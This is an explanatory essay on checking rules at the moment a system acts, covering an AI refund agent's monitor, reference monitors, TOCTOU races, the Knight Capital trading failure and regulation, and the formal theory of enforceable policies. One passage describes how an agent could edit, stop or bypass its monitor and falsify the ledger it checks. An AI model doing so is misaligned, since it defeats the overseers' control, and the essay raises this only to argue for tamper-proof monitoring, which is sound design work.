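# Checking a rule at the moment an autonomous system acts

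## Three times at which a rule can be checked

A run-time check is an automated test that decides, just before a system's action takes effect, whether that action breaks a rule. Operating systems use such checks to keep one user's programs out of another user's files. Brokers use them on stock orders before the orders go through, and some aircraft have them as a last defence against a crash. Builders of AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as sending an email or running a command) now use them on those steps too. An organisation can also enforce the same rule earlier, by reviewing the system's planned actions, or later, by reviewing a record of what it did. The timing determines which facts the check can use and what anybody can still do about a violation.

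A constraint is a rule about what a system may do, stated so that a machine can decide whether a given action breaks it. The monitor is the component that watches actions and makes that decision. The enforcement point is the place where the system applies that decision to the action.

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of "at most 500 dollars per customer per day". Before a machine can check even this short rule, somebody has to decide whether a customer is a person or an account, when the day begins, and which refunds count. If the shop chooses accounts, local midnight, and every refund in its ledger, a person with two accounts can collect 1,000 dollars in a day without breaking the rule, so a monitor that checks the rule will not flag the refunds.

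### The plan, the request and the log

A pre-action check evaluates a plan, a program or a request for approval before any concrete action is ready to run. For example, at nine in the morning the agent reads two complaints from one customer and plans to pay 300 dollars for a broken lamp and 150 for a late sofa once the returns desk confirms the details. The total is 450 dollars, and the plan passes. If the agent had planned to pay 300 and 250, the check would have rejected the plan before any money moved, and the agent could have worked out a smaller settlement. But the check uses only the facts available at nine. If a colleague refunds the same customer 100 dollars over the phone at ten, the approved plan would bring the total to 550 dollars, which the check would have rejected.

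An at-action check evaluates the concrete action and the current state just before the action takes effect. Suppose the agent refunds the lamp, which brings the ledger to 400 dollars, and then requests 150 for the sofa. The monitor adds the two figures and blocks the second refund because the total would exceed the limit. But because it checks one request at a time, it would have paid the first refund in the plan for 300 and 250 dollars and blocked the second, leaving the customer with only part of the settlement.

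A post-action check happens after the action has taken effect. The next morning, a clerk adds up all of the day's refunds from the log, without time pressure. If an account received 600 dollars, the clerk can report it, ask for the money back or correct the books, but can no longer prevent the payment.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on language-model agents by the same three moments, except that its run-time category also includes checks a few steps ahead. It describes similar limits. A check before execution needs the complete plan, and a run-time check cannot cover actions the agent has yet to generate. Of the 38 studies surveyed, 15 check before execution, 8 at run time and 6 afterwards, while the other 9 have no definite moment.

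Checking afterwards is sometimes enough. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an army that learns the enemy has read its tactical plan and can then write another. They had doubts about relying on later checks in computers, where a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it.

The commit point, the last point at which anyone can still withhold the effect, separates an at-action check from a post-action one. If the shop's bank pays instantly, the commit point is the moment the payment instruction leaves the shop's server. If the shop instead sends the bank all its refunds in one file at six in the evening, a refund requested at two has its commit point at six, and a check at five can still stop it. A designer can therefore allow more time for checks by moving the commit point later, but this makes refunds slower.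 Some systems can also restore an earlier state after the effect (a rollback), which works for database entries but much less well for money that a customer has already withdrawn.

### Inside a run-time check

Suppose the agent issues a refund by calling a function with an account number and an amount. The monitor first has to intercept the call. In practice the agent calls a wrapper, which holds the request until there is a decision, and only the wrapper can call the function that moves money. Next the monitor reads the arguments (account 4417, 150 dollars) and whatever part of the state the rule mentions, here the account's total since midnight. Then it evaluates the rule. With *T* for the recorded total and *a* for the amount, the condition is

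$$T + a \le 500.$$

The last part is to apply the result. The simplest options are to allow the action or block it. The monitor can also alter the action, for instance by paying the 100 dollars left in the day's allowance instead of 150, but the agent will then quote the customer the wrong figure unless the wrapper reports the change. It can hold the action and ask a person, though the facts may change before the person answers. If the action can be undone, the monitor can also let it run provisionally and reverse it if the rule turns out to forbid it.

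The comparison is simple, so most errors in a check like this will come from the facts it uses. If the bank has returned a payment but the ledger still counts it, the monitor may block a permitted refund (a false block). If the phone refund has not yet reached the ledger, the monitor may allow a forbidden refund (a missed violation). A separate mathematical theory covers which rules a monitor could enforce if its facts were perfect but it had only the actions so far to go on.

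Sometimes the ledger does not respond, and the monitor cannot decide whether to allow the refund. A monitor that blocks the refund in this case fails closed, and one that allows it fails open. Failing closed leaves the shop with a queue of annoyed customers. Failing open suspends the limit for as long as the outage lasts, so anyone who can cause an outage can suspend the limit.

Saltzer and Schroeder defend a closely related principle, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965: refuse by default, and list the conditions for permission. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to shut out somebody who should have had access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let somebody in, which nobody may notice in normal use. The same reasoning favours failing closed for refunds, since a shop will hear about blocked refunds within the hour. This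 reasoning only applies when doing nothing is safe, so it doesn't apply to a car whose brakes wait for a monitor's permission.

### The reference monitor

The classic account of what makes a monitor trustworthy is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study considered the threat from a malicious user who has legitimate access to the machine and can write arbitrary programs for it. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

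Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a user can modify protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, because any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it always works correctly.

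The report applied these requirements to a contemporary machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

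Saltzer and Schroeder call the second requirement complete mediation, and they apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For the shop, this means listing every way money can reach a customer, including store credit, manual corrections in the accounts and the phone desk. A monitor on the agent's refund function covers none of these three.

An agent with general-purpose tools makes all of this harder. Suppose the refund agent can also run commands, and the monitor is a script in the agent's working directory that reads the number 500 from a settings file. The agent can edit the number or stop the script. It can also delete rows from the ledger to lower the total, or find the bank password and send a payment without calling the refund function. The script is small, but the agent can tamper with it and bypass it. Even an agent that isn't hostile might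 do this, because a language model that is told to get a refund through and then sees an error message about a limit might treat the limit as a fault to repair. Anderson's report warned of a user who modifies the operating system to suspend its controls, and the agent here has the same powers as that user.

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the standard solution with a hardware example. A register in the processor holds the boundaries of the memory that a program may use. If any program could change those boundaries freely, they would protect nothing, so the processor accepts new ones only while a special bit is on. A user program can turn that bit on only by handing control to a supervisor program. The shop can get equivalent protection by running the monitor on a separate server that the agent's tools cannot reach. The bank password should be kept only on that server. The ledger needs the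 same protection, because the monitor gives a wrong answer if the total it compares against has been falsified.

### The gap between check and use

A monitor can meet all of Anderson's requirements and still let a violation through, because the facts can change after the monitor reads them. The time between a check and the action that relies on it is the check-to-use gap. Security researchers call the resulting fault time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU.

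The textbook case comes from the Unix operating system, and Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe it in detail. Some Unix programs run with the administrator's full privileges even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program is to save data in a file that the user has named, /tmp/X. It should do so only if the user could have written to that file without special privileges, so it makes two calls to the operating system:

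1. access, which tests whether the user may write to /tmp/X;
2. open, which opens /tmp/X for writing.

Between the two calls, the user deletes /tmp/X and makes that name refer to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file with the administrator's privileges, even though it checked a different file. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw. Linux man-pages' *Manual of ACCESS(2) (v6.01)* warns that checking a file this way before opening it creates a security hole, and advises programmers to avoid the access() call.

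Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions for the flaw. The program must leave an interval between check and use, and someone must be able to use that interval to change what the check established. If the user could not alter the directory containing /tmp/X, the interval would still exist but would be harmless.

One classic remedy is to bind to the object instead of its name. Unix looks up a path name afresh each time it is used. Opening a file gives the program a file descriptor, which keeps referring to that file whatever happens to the name. If the program opens the file first, then checks it and writes to it through the descriptor, the check and the write apply to the same file. Another user may still be able to change the file's contents.

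The other remedy is to combine the check and the use in one operation. Programs often need to create a file only if no file of that name exists, and a separate test would leave a gap before the file is created. The Open Group's *open, openat*, the Unix standard's page on the open call, defines two options that together make the test and the creation atomic, meaning that the system carries them out as one indivisible step. The guarantee holds only against other threads that open the same name in the same directory with the same two options.

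Refunds can go wrong in the same way without an attacker. Suppose the shop runs two copies of its agent, one for email and one for chat, and a customer who has had no refunds today writes to each about a different order. Each copy requests a 300-dollar refund.

| Time (seconds) | Email request | Chat request | Ledger total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | monitor reads a total of 0 | | 0 |
| 0.05 | | monitor reads a total of 0 | 0 |
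| 0.10 | 0 + 300 ≤ 500, allow | | 0 |
| 0.15 | | 0 + 300 ≤ 500, allow | 0 |
| 0.40 | shop pays and records 300 | | 300 |
| 0.45 | | shop pays and records 300 | 600 |

Both decisions were correct given the facts the monitor read, but the customer has 100 dollars too much. Ordinary traffic met Bishop and Dilger's second condition.

The remedy here is a single operation in which the ledger adds 300 to the total if the result stays within 500 and otherwise refuses, with no other request handled between the check and the addition. The first request to arrive takes the total to 300, and the ledger refuses the second because it would take the total to 600. Binding to the object does not help, because the account number already identifies the right account and it is the total that changes.

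That indivisible step only reserves part of the day's allowance, and the bank makes the payment afterwards. The limit holds as long as every payment has its own reservation and no reservation pays out twice. An automatic retry after a network error can easily cause a second payout. As with the file options, the protection has a limited scope, and the gap returns if the phone desk pays customers without going through the ledger's combined operation.

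### Narrowing the gap and closing it

For the sofa refund, the check on the plan came five hours before the payment. A check on the request might come a tenth of a second before it, and there is no gap when the check and the payment are combined in one operation. A check on the log has no such gap either, because by then the facts are settled and the payment has been made.

Some arithmetic gives an idea of what the narrowing is worth. If other refunds to the same account arrive at random, λ per hour on average, the probability that at least one falls within a gap of *g* hours is

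$$1 - e^{-\lambda g}.$$

If such refunds arrive at random, one every ten hours on average, the chance that one falls within a five-hour gap is about 39 percent. For a gap of a tenth of a second, it is about 3 in a million. These figures are upper bounds on the risk, because some of those refunds would not push the total over the limit. However, random arrival is a generous assumption. The two requests in the table came close together because one customer wrote two messages in one sitting, and the attacker in the Unix case chooses the moment. A shorter gap protects well against coincidence but much less well against somebody who can trigger the change on purpose. Reusing the result of an earlier check saves time but lengthens the gap, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to view the practice with scepticism.

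Many systems can only narrow the gap between the check and the action. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a check for agents that operate web pages. Immediately before each action, it tests whether the page has changed since the agent read it. This cuts the gap from the seconds the model spends planning to on the order of a hundred milliseconds. Some gap remains because browsers offer no operation that combines the test and the click, and the page's own scripts keep running between them. The shop can close the gap completely with an atomic check in the ledger, which both holds the total and can reserve the allowance.

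## Knight Capital and the rule that orders be checked before they reach the market

The shop in the refund example can put its monitor at the point where money leaves. The American stockbroker Knight Capital ran most of its checks earlier in the process, and on 1 August 2012 a fault at a later stage cost it more than 460 million dollars. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

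### Old code on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. A router called SMARS was one of its main systems for sending orders to the market. It received a "parent" order, say to buy 1,000 shares for a customer, and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues.

The router once had a function called Power Peg, which counted shares as venues filled the child orders and stopped sending orders when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg. After that, nothing in Power Peg would stop it from sending child orders once the parent order was full.

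In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

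On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders for 212 small parent orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it did not own in another 74. It lost the 460 million dollars on these positions.

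Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the flag then started Power Peg on those too.

### Where Knight's checks sat

Knight had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders inside the firm, all of which came before the router. But the 212 parent orders were ordinary, and the error arose after those controls. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control just before orders left for the market. Knight did not have complete mediation because the upstream controls applied to parent orders, while the actions that took effect were child orders.

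The SEC's example of a missing control is a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders that entered it. To make it, a monitor needs the size of the parent order, *Q*, the number of shares already traded, *F*, and the number in child orders that are out at a venue but not yet filled, *O*. A new child order for *c* shares may leave only if

$$F + O + c \le Q.$$

If a parent order is for 1,000 shares, with 700 bought and 200 more on order, the monitor allows a child order for 100 and blocks the next one. If the monitor left out *O*, it would allow a child order for 300, and the customer could end up with 1,200 shares. The two refund requests created the same race. Knight's position limits for its trading groups had the same defect, since they ignored outstanding orders.

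Knight already had the data for this comparison, because another part of its order system had recorded that the parent orders were filled. That information never reached the router. Power Peg had counted filled shares until Knight moved the counting step. So the comparison, like the refund monitor, should run outside the code it is meant to stop.

The comparison would not catch every error. If a customer types 100,000 instead of 1,000, the child orders will add up to the wrong total, so a firm still needs the upstream controls. The comparison would also have missed an error at Knight in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly kept using test data to generate price quotes after real trading began, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Those quotes did not come from a customer's order, so there was no parent order to compare them with.

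From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Anyone who understood the first email had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, people could not react fast enough. Over the 45 minutes, the router averaged about 1,500 trades a second and added about 2.5 million dollars a second to the unwanted positions. Many of these trades went into an account for executions that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, which trading at the average pace would exceed in less than a second, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff noticed positions building up in the account,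 but it held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. Their main risk display showed positions only after the trades, did not show the limits, gave no automatic warnings, and fell behind when volume was high. Better accounting would only have given them an accurate figure for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

A pre-action check might have prevented all of this with little effort. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server, but such a review guards against only one cause. The comparison at the router's exit works whatever makes the router send too many orders, including causes nobody has thought of.

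### The American and European rules

Knight was already legally required to check orders before they reached the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that provide this access to customers. These brokers must have automated controls that block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

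The broker must also manage these controls itself. Otherwise, a trader in a hurry could loosen the limits on its own orders. National Law Review reports a narrow exception in 2014 guidance from the SEC's staff. A broker may hand over certain regulatory controls to a client that is itself a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.

Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule came in and concluded that it complied. The reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the review could not reveal missing controls.

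The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets separate duties for different stages of algorithmic trading. Before a firm uses a trading algorithm, the firm must test it and have a designated person authorise it. Article 15 requires limits, applied before an order is sent, on the order's price, value and volume and on the number of messages the firm sends. Article 16 requires people to monitor trading as it happens, with automatic alerts within five seconds. Article 17 requires continuous controls after trades, including a comparison of the firm's own records with those of its trading venues and brokers.

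Regulators call the Article 15 controls "pre-trade" because a trade happens only when a venue matches an order with somebody else's. But they are at-action checks, since they allow or block a specific order as it is about to leave. The regulation's pre-action checks are the tests and the authorisation. The difference between Articles 15 and 16 is large at Knight's speed, because five seconds of its average trading came to about 7,400 trades and 12 million dollars of positions.

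After a firm sends an order to a venue, it can still withdraw the order while it waits for a match. Article 12 therefore requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. The commit point for a waiting order is the match, but an order that trades on arrival can't be cancelled this way.

Venues also have their own checks. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires a venue's system to reject an order that breaches a limit. This can stop an absurdly large order, but a venue could not make the comparison that Knight lacked, because it does not know the size of the parent order or what the broker has sent elsewhere.

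In a non-binding briefing in February 2026, more than thirteen years after Knight's loss, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), explicitly asked for that comparison. The regulator expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to avoid loops in the algorithm. The briefing followed a review of pre-trade controls across the EU, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. ESMA found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices differed and were not always robust.

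The situation in Britain is similar. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money and judged that all of them had adequate pre-trade controls. Many apply the controls on an internal server, so an order that breaches them cannot leave the firm's gateway. Knight needed controls at that point. The weaknesses were mostly in management. Some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for the controls, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked. The FCA required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

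### Choosing the limits

The parent order supplies the limit for the comparison at the router's exit, so nobody has to judge what is normal. Most other controls require someone to choose a limit, and one that seems reasonable can fail to stop a disaster. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would probably have let them through. Knight also had a price control, which kept orders within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market at the time the router received the parent order. It did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, a stock's price could have moved by 9 percent without the control blocking any orders.

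Suppose a broker buys and sells at most 50 million dollars of shares a minute on a normal day, and 200 million on its busiest day of the year. A limit of 60 million a minute would block its customers on the day they most want to trade. A limit of 300 million would let them trade, but Knight's unwanted positions grew by about 150 million a minute on average, so its router could have run for the full 45 minutes without reaching that limit. A second limit on the total traded since the morning would help, because a fault's trades add up even if they stay under the per-minute limit.

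ESMA recommends both soft and hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader can override it, preferably by retyping something. A hard block stops the order, and traders may not override it themselves or get round it by splitting the order. Under the European regulation, a firm can still send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it. According to the copy of the briefing published by the Dutch regulator, AFM, firms should also count how often each control is triggered and use the counts when they revise the limits. If a limit has never blocked an order, it may be too high to be useful, or there may have been no errors to block, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

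### Delay, shared totals and half-finished trades

Every check delays the order, and another trader may take the shares in the meantime. At 1,500 orders a second, a monitor that handles them one after another has about two thirds of a millisecond for each. Comparing a few numbers in the computer's own memory takes far less than that, but fetching one from another machine can take up much of that time.

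This makes some totals harder to check than others. The server that splits a parent order can count the child orders itself, but checking a capital threshold for the whole firm requires information from every server. If every server checks a central counter before sending an order, the total can be exact, but each order has to wait for the counter, and all trading stops if the counter fails and the servers block orders they can't check. The firm can instead divide the threshold among the servers. If eight servers split 80 million dollars equally, each can check its own orders against a 10 million dollar limit, but a server with 12 million dollars of orders will block some of them even if the other seven are idle.

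A third design lets each server keep its own count and exchange totals with the others at intervals. If *n* servers can each commit *r* dollars a second and they exchange totals every *s* seconds, the firm can overshoot its threshold by up to about

$$n \times r \times s.$$

For eight servers, each at a million dollars a second, and an exchange every half second, that is 4 million dollars. The firm can allow for this by setting the threshold 4 million dollars lower, provided a faulty server cannot exceed the rate *r*. Whichever design the firm chooses, the European regulation requires it to count an order against the Article 15 limits as soon as it sends the order, without waiting for the trade, so the order reserves part of the allowance, as with refunds.

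Blocking an order can also do harm. Suppose a firm buys 10 million dollars of an index fund and plans to sell 10 million dollars of the shares in that index to protect itself against a general fall in the market. If the firm reaches a limit after the purchase, the monitor blocks the sale and leaves the firm fully exposed to a fall. The monitor could reserve the allowance for both orders before it releases the first, although the second may still fail to find a buyer. Or it could always let through orders that reduce the firm's exposure, but it needs accurate positions to identify them, and Knight's risk display was getting positions wrong on 1 August 2012.

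The European regulation addresses part of this problem. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and it must have another way to manage the orders and positions the algorithm leaves behind. Article 15 has no exception for the second half of a hedged trade. The firm can ask for an override, but a person must approve it, and the market may move before they do.

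## What a monitor can guarantee when it sees one step at a time

The refund monitor and the comparison that Knight lacked both decide on one action at a time, using only what has happened so far. Even if such a monitor always had correct facts, intercepted every action and decided instantly, there would still be rules it could not enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out this limit for monitors whose only response is to stop the program just before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems are monitors of this kind.

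### Safety properties

An execution, or run, is the sequence of steps a program takes, such as "read a file, send a message, read a file". A run can be infinite, as when a server never shuts down. A property is a rule that one can test on each run separately. A program satisfies a property if every run it could produce passes the test.

A safety property is a property whose violations always show at some finite step, after which nothing can repair them. Write *P* for the set of runs that obey the rule, σ for a run, and σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

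$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P,$$

where τ is any continuation. The refund limit is a safety property. If the shop pays a customer 550 dollars in a day, the violation shows at the payment that crosses 500, and the shop will have paid too much that day whatever anyone does afterwards.

A monitor cannot detect a violation of the rule "every request is eventually answered" at any particular step, because an unanswered request may still get an answer later. Rules like this, which any finite run can still go on to satisfy, are called liveness properties.

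Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. The monitor cannot use future steps, so it must halt any run that breaks the rule after a finite number of steps. It also cannot count on later steps to repair a violation, because the program might end first. For example, suppose a program must close every file it opens. Opening a file breaks this rule until the program closes the file. If the monitor allows the opening, the program may crash and leave the file open, but halting the program there would also stop the runs that would have closed the file. A halting monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at some finite step and cannot be repaired later, which is the definition of a safety property.

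A halting monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that it can enforce a safety property exactly when a computer can decide whether any given finite run obeys the property and a program that does nothing also obeys it. The second condition is needed because the monitor's last resort is to stop the program before its first step. Under a safety property, the beginning of a legal run is always legal too, so the monitor can also stop the program at any later point without breaking the rule.

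### A monitor with two states

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Suppose the rule applies to one secret file. The monitor then needs only two states, "not read" and "read". In the "not read" state it allows every step, and reading the file moves it to the "read" state, where it allows every step except sending a message.

| Step | The program attempts to | State before | Decision | State after |
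| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | send a message | not read | allow | not read |
| 2 | read the secret file | not read | allow | read |
| 3 | read an ordinary file | read | allow | read |
| 4 | send a message | read | halt the program | |

Schneider calls such a machine a security automaton. The refund monitor is one, with a state for each possible daily total. Several halting monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules, because each only stops runs early, which never violates a safety property.

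Defining "send a message" is harder than building the automaton, because Schneider's rule also needs complete mediation, which means the monitor must check every action that could send one. An agent could put the secret in the address of a web page it requests, or in the name of a file on a shared drive.

The rule is also stricter than its purpose requires. Once the program has read the file, the monitor blocks even messages unrelated to its contents. The file's owner wants nobody to learn the contents from the program's messages, but no monitor of this sort can enforce exactly that.

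### Rules about runs that did not happen

Suppose a secret file contains either "yes" or "no". Program A reads the file and sends the message "Monday" in both cases. Program B reads it and sends "Monday" for yes and "Tuesday" for no. If the file contains "yes", both programs read it and send "Monday", so the monitor has to treat them alike. But program B's message reveals the secret to anyone who knows how the program works, while program A's message reveals nothing.

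Programs A and B differ in what each would have sent if the file had contained "no". Rules about information flow compare several possible runs in this way, so they are not properties in Schneider's sense, let alone safety properties. He points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce some stricter rule. For example, a ban on messages after the file is read stops program B, but also program A.

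A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce a deadline in real time, because halting the program does not stop the clock. This is true even though "Every request gets an answer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a violation is detectable as soon as the time is up. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program at the limit, although the customer still gets no answer. Similarly, in Schneider's example from commerce, a monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service after a customer pays, but it cannot make the program deliver.

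Analyzing a program before it runs can settle some of these questions. A tool that has the program's text can reason about all its possible runs at once, so it can tell program A from program B and, for some programs, prove that every request gets an answer. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is correct, the recipient needs no monitor for that rule.

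No tool can answer such questions for every program. Large systems also have so many possible states that the analysis becomes impractical, as Cassar notes in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018). A monitor can work where the analysis fails because it doesn't have to accept or reject the whole program. If a program sends a message after reading the file only in some rare case that the analysis cannot resolve, the monitor can let the program run and halt it if that case arises. Ligatti and colleagues cite a proof by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that a monitor with access to the program's text can enforce strictly more properties than analysis before the run.

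An auditor has the complete log of a finished run. If the log ends with an unanswered request, the auditor can establish a violation that was not visible at any earlier step. But the log covers only one run, so the auditor cannot tell program A from program B without running the program again on a different file.

### Monitors that edit the run

In 2002, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can change a run and let it continue, which is less drastic than halting the program over one bad step. Their edit automaton can suppress an action, insert one that the program did not attempt, or delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later. During the delay, the program carries on as if the action had taken effect.

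*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the example of a market where anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples, either before or after taking them. If the customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment until the customer takes the apples, and allows other actions in between. If the customer takes the apples first, they must pay next. The table shows how the monitor handles one customer.

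| The customer attempts to | What takes effect | What the monitor has stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pay for 3 apples | nothing yet | a payment for 3 |
| browse | browsing | a payment for 3 |
| take 3 apples | taking 3 apples and paying for them | nothing |
| take 2 apples | nothing yet | 2 apples to pay for |
| browse | a warning, and the session ends | nothing |

A halting monitor would have had to refuse the payment on the first line, because if the session had ended there, the customer would have paid and received nothing. The edit automaton holds the payment and releases it together with the apples. The attempt to take two more apples never takes effect.

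Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by its soundness and transparency. Soundness requires every run that takes effect to obey the rule, and transparency requires the monitor to preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound. In the market example, the monitor changed the order of the first payment and the apples. Ligatti and colleagues count both orders as the same purchase, so the change is compatible with transparency.

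How much editing helps depends on how strictly transparency is defined. Under the strictest definition, every action of a legal run must take effect before the program attempts the next one. With this requirement, if the program might do anything, edit automata can enforce only safety properties, as halting monitors do. In the file example, the monitor would have to hold back the opening in case the program never closes the file, and that would already interfere with a run that may turn out to be legal.

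A monitor that may delay actions can enforce any rule that a computer can test on a finished run, provided that every run ends and the rule allows doing nothing. It holds back every action until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them all and starts holding again. In the market example, this general method would also have delayed the browsing, which the purpose-built monitor let through.

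The method can fail on runs that never end. A server might always open the next file before it closes the last one. It closes every file eventually, so the run is legal, but some file is always open after the first step, so the monitor would hold back the server's actions forever. In the 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues showed that delay works for what they call renewal properties. Under such a property, an infinite run is legal exactly when it obeys the rule at infinitely many points along the way. One example is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, but the monitor can enforce it by holding back every action until the audit.

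All of this assumes that the monitor can hold an action back without changing the world. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and see how the program handles the reply before deciding whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Knight's router also depended on outside responses, since it could not detect whether an order had traded until the order reached a venue. By contrast, the shop that sends its bank one file at six o'clock can hold a refund all afternoon. Databases can similarly hold back changes until a group of them is complete.

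A monitor also cannot insert every action. For example, it cannot insert a document with someone's digital signature without that person's private key. Bauer and colleagues point out that monitors that edit are harder to combine than those that halt, because one monitor may insert an action that another forbids.

### Actions that a monitor can observe but not stop

Schneider's deadline example shows that a monitor may receive a signal, such as the tick of a clock, without being able to prevent the event. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this into the theory. They divide actions into those that the monitor can stop and those that it can only observe, and they illustrate the difference with two rules:

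- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three units of time.

Both rules are safety properties. The monitor can enforce the rule on logins, even though it controls neither the failures nor the clock, because it can observe a failure, count ticks, and block any login that comes too early. It cannot enforce the rule on deliveries, because the run is still legal three ticks after the request and the monitor cannot block the fourth tick, which breaks the rule.

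In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every run that breaks it becomes irreparable at an action the monitor can stop. Basin and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient if doing nothing is legal and a computer can decide which finite runs can still be part of a legal run. Schneider's earlier condition was necessary but not sufficient, as the deadline example shows.

The result means the refund shop should write its rule about what the agent pays. Suppose the monitor controls the agent's refunds but can only observe the phone desk's refunds in the ledger. It can't enforce "no customer receives more than 500 dollars a day", because the agent might pay 450 dollars, which the rule allows, and the phone desk might then pay another 100. It can enforce "the agent pays no refund that would take the customer's total for the day above 500 dollars". The shop could keep the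 total within 500 dollars by reserving part of the allowance for the phone desk, but only if something else limits what the phone desk pays.

The timing of a failure can also make a rule unenforceable. Basin and colleagues consider a system that must undo its steps in reverse order after a failure, before it does anything else. If a second failure occurs partway through, the system has broken the rule, and a monitor that can only observe failures cannot prevent this. A designer who finds this out early can add a provision for repeated failures.

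If a rule is a finite automaton, like the one for the secret file, an algorithm can determine whether a monitor with given controls could enforce it and, if so, build the monitor. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the algorithm may take impractically long on large rules. The undo rule needs a more powerful automaton with an unlimited stack, because the monitor must store all the steps in order. Basin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide enforceability for every rule of that type.

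### How a step-by-step check reaches a dead end

Halting a program never violates a safety property, so Schneider's monitor can wait until each step to decide whether to allow it. A monitor on a physical machine often can't rely on halting. If a car is heading for a cliff, switching off its controller does not stop it, and a check that acts only when the next metre would take the car over the edge is too late.

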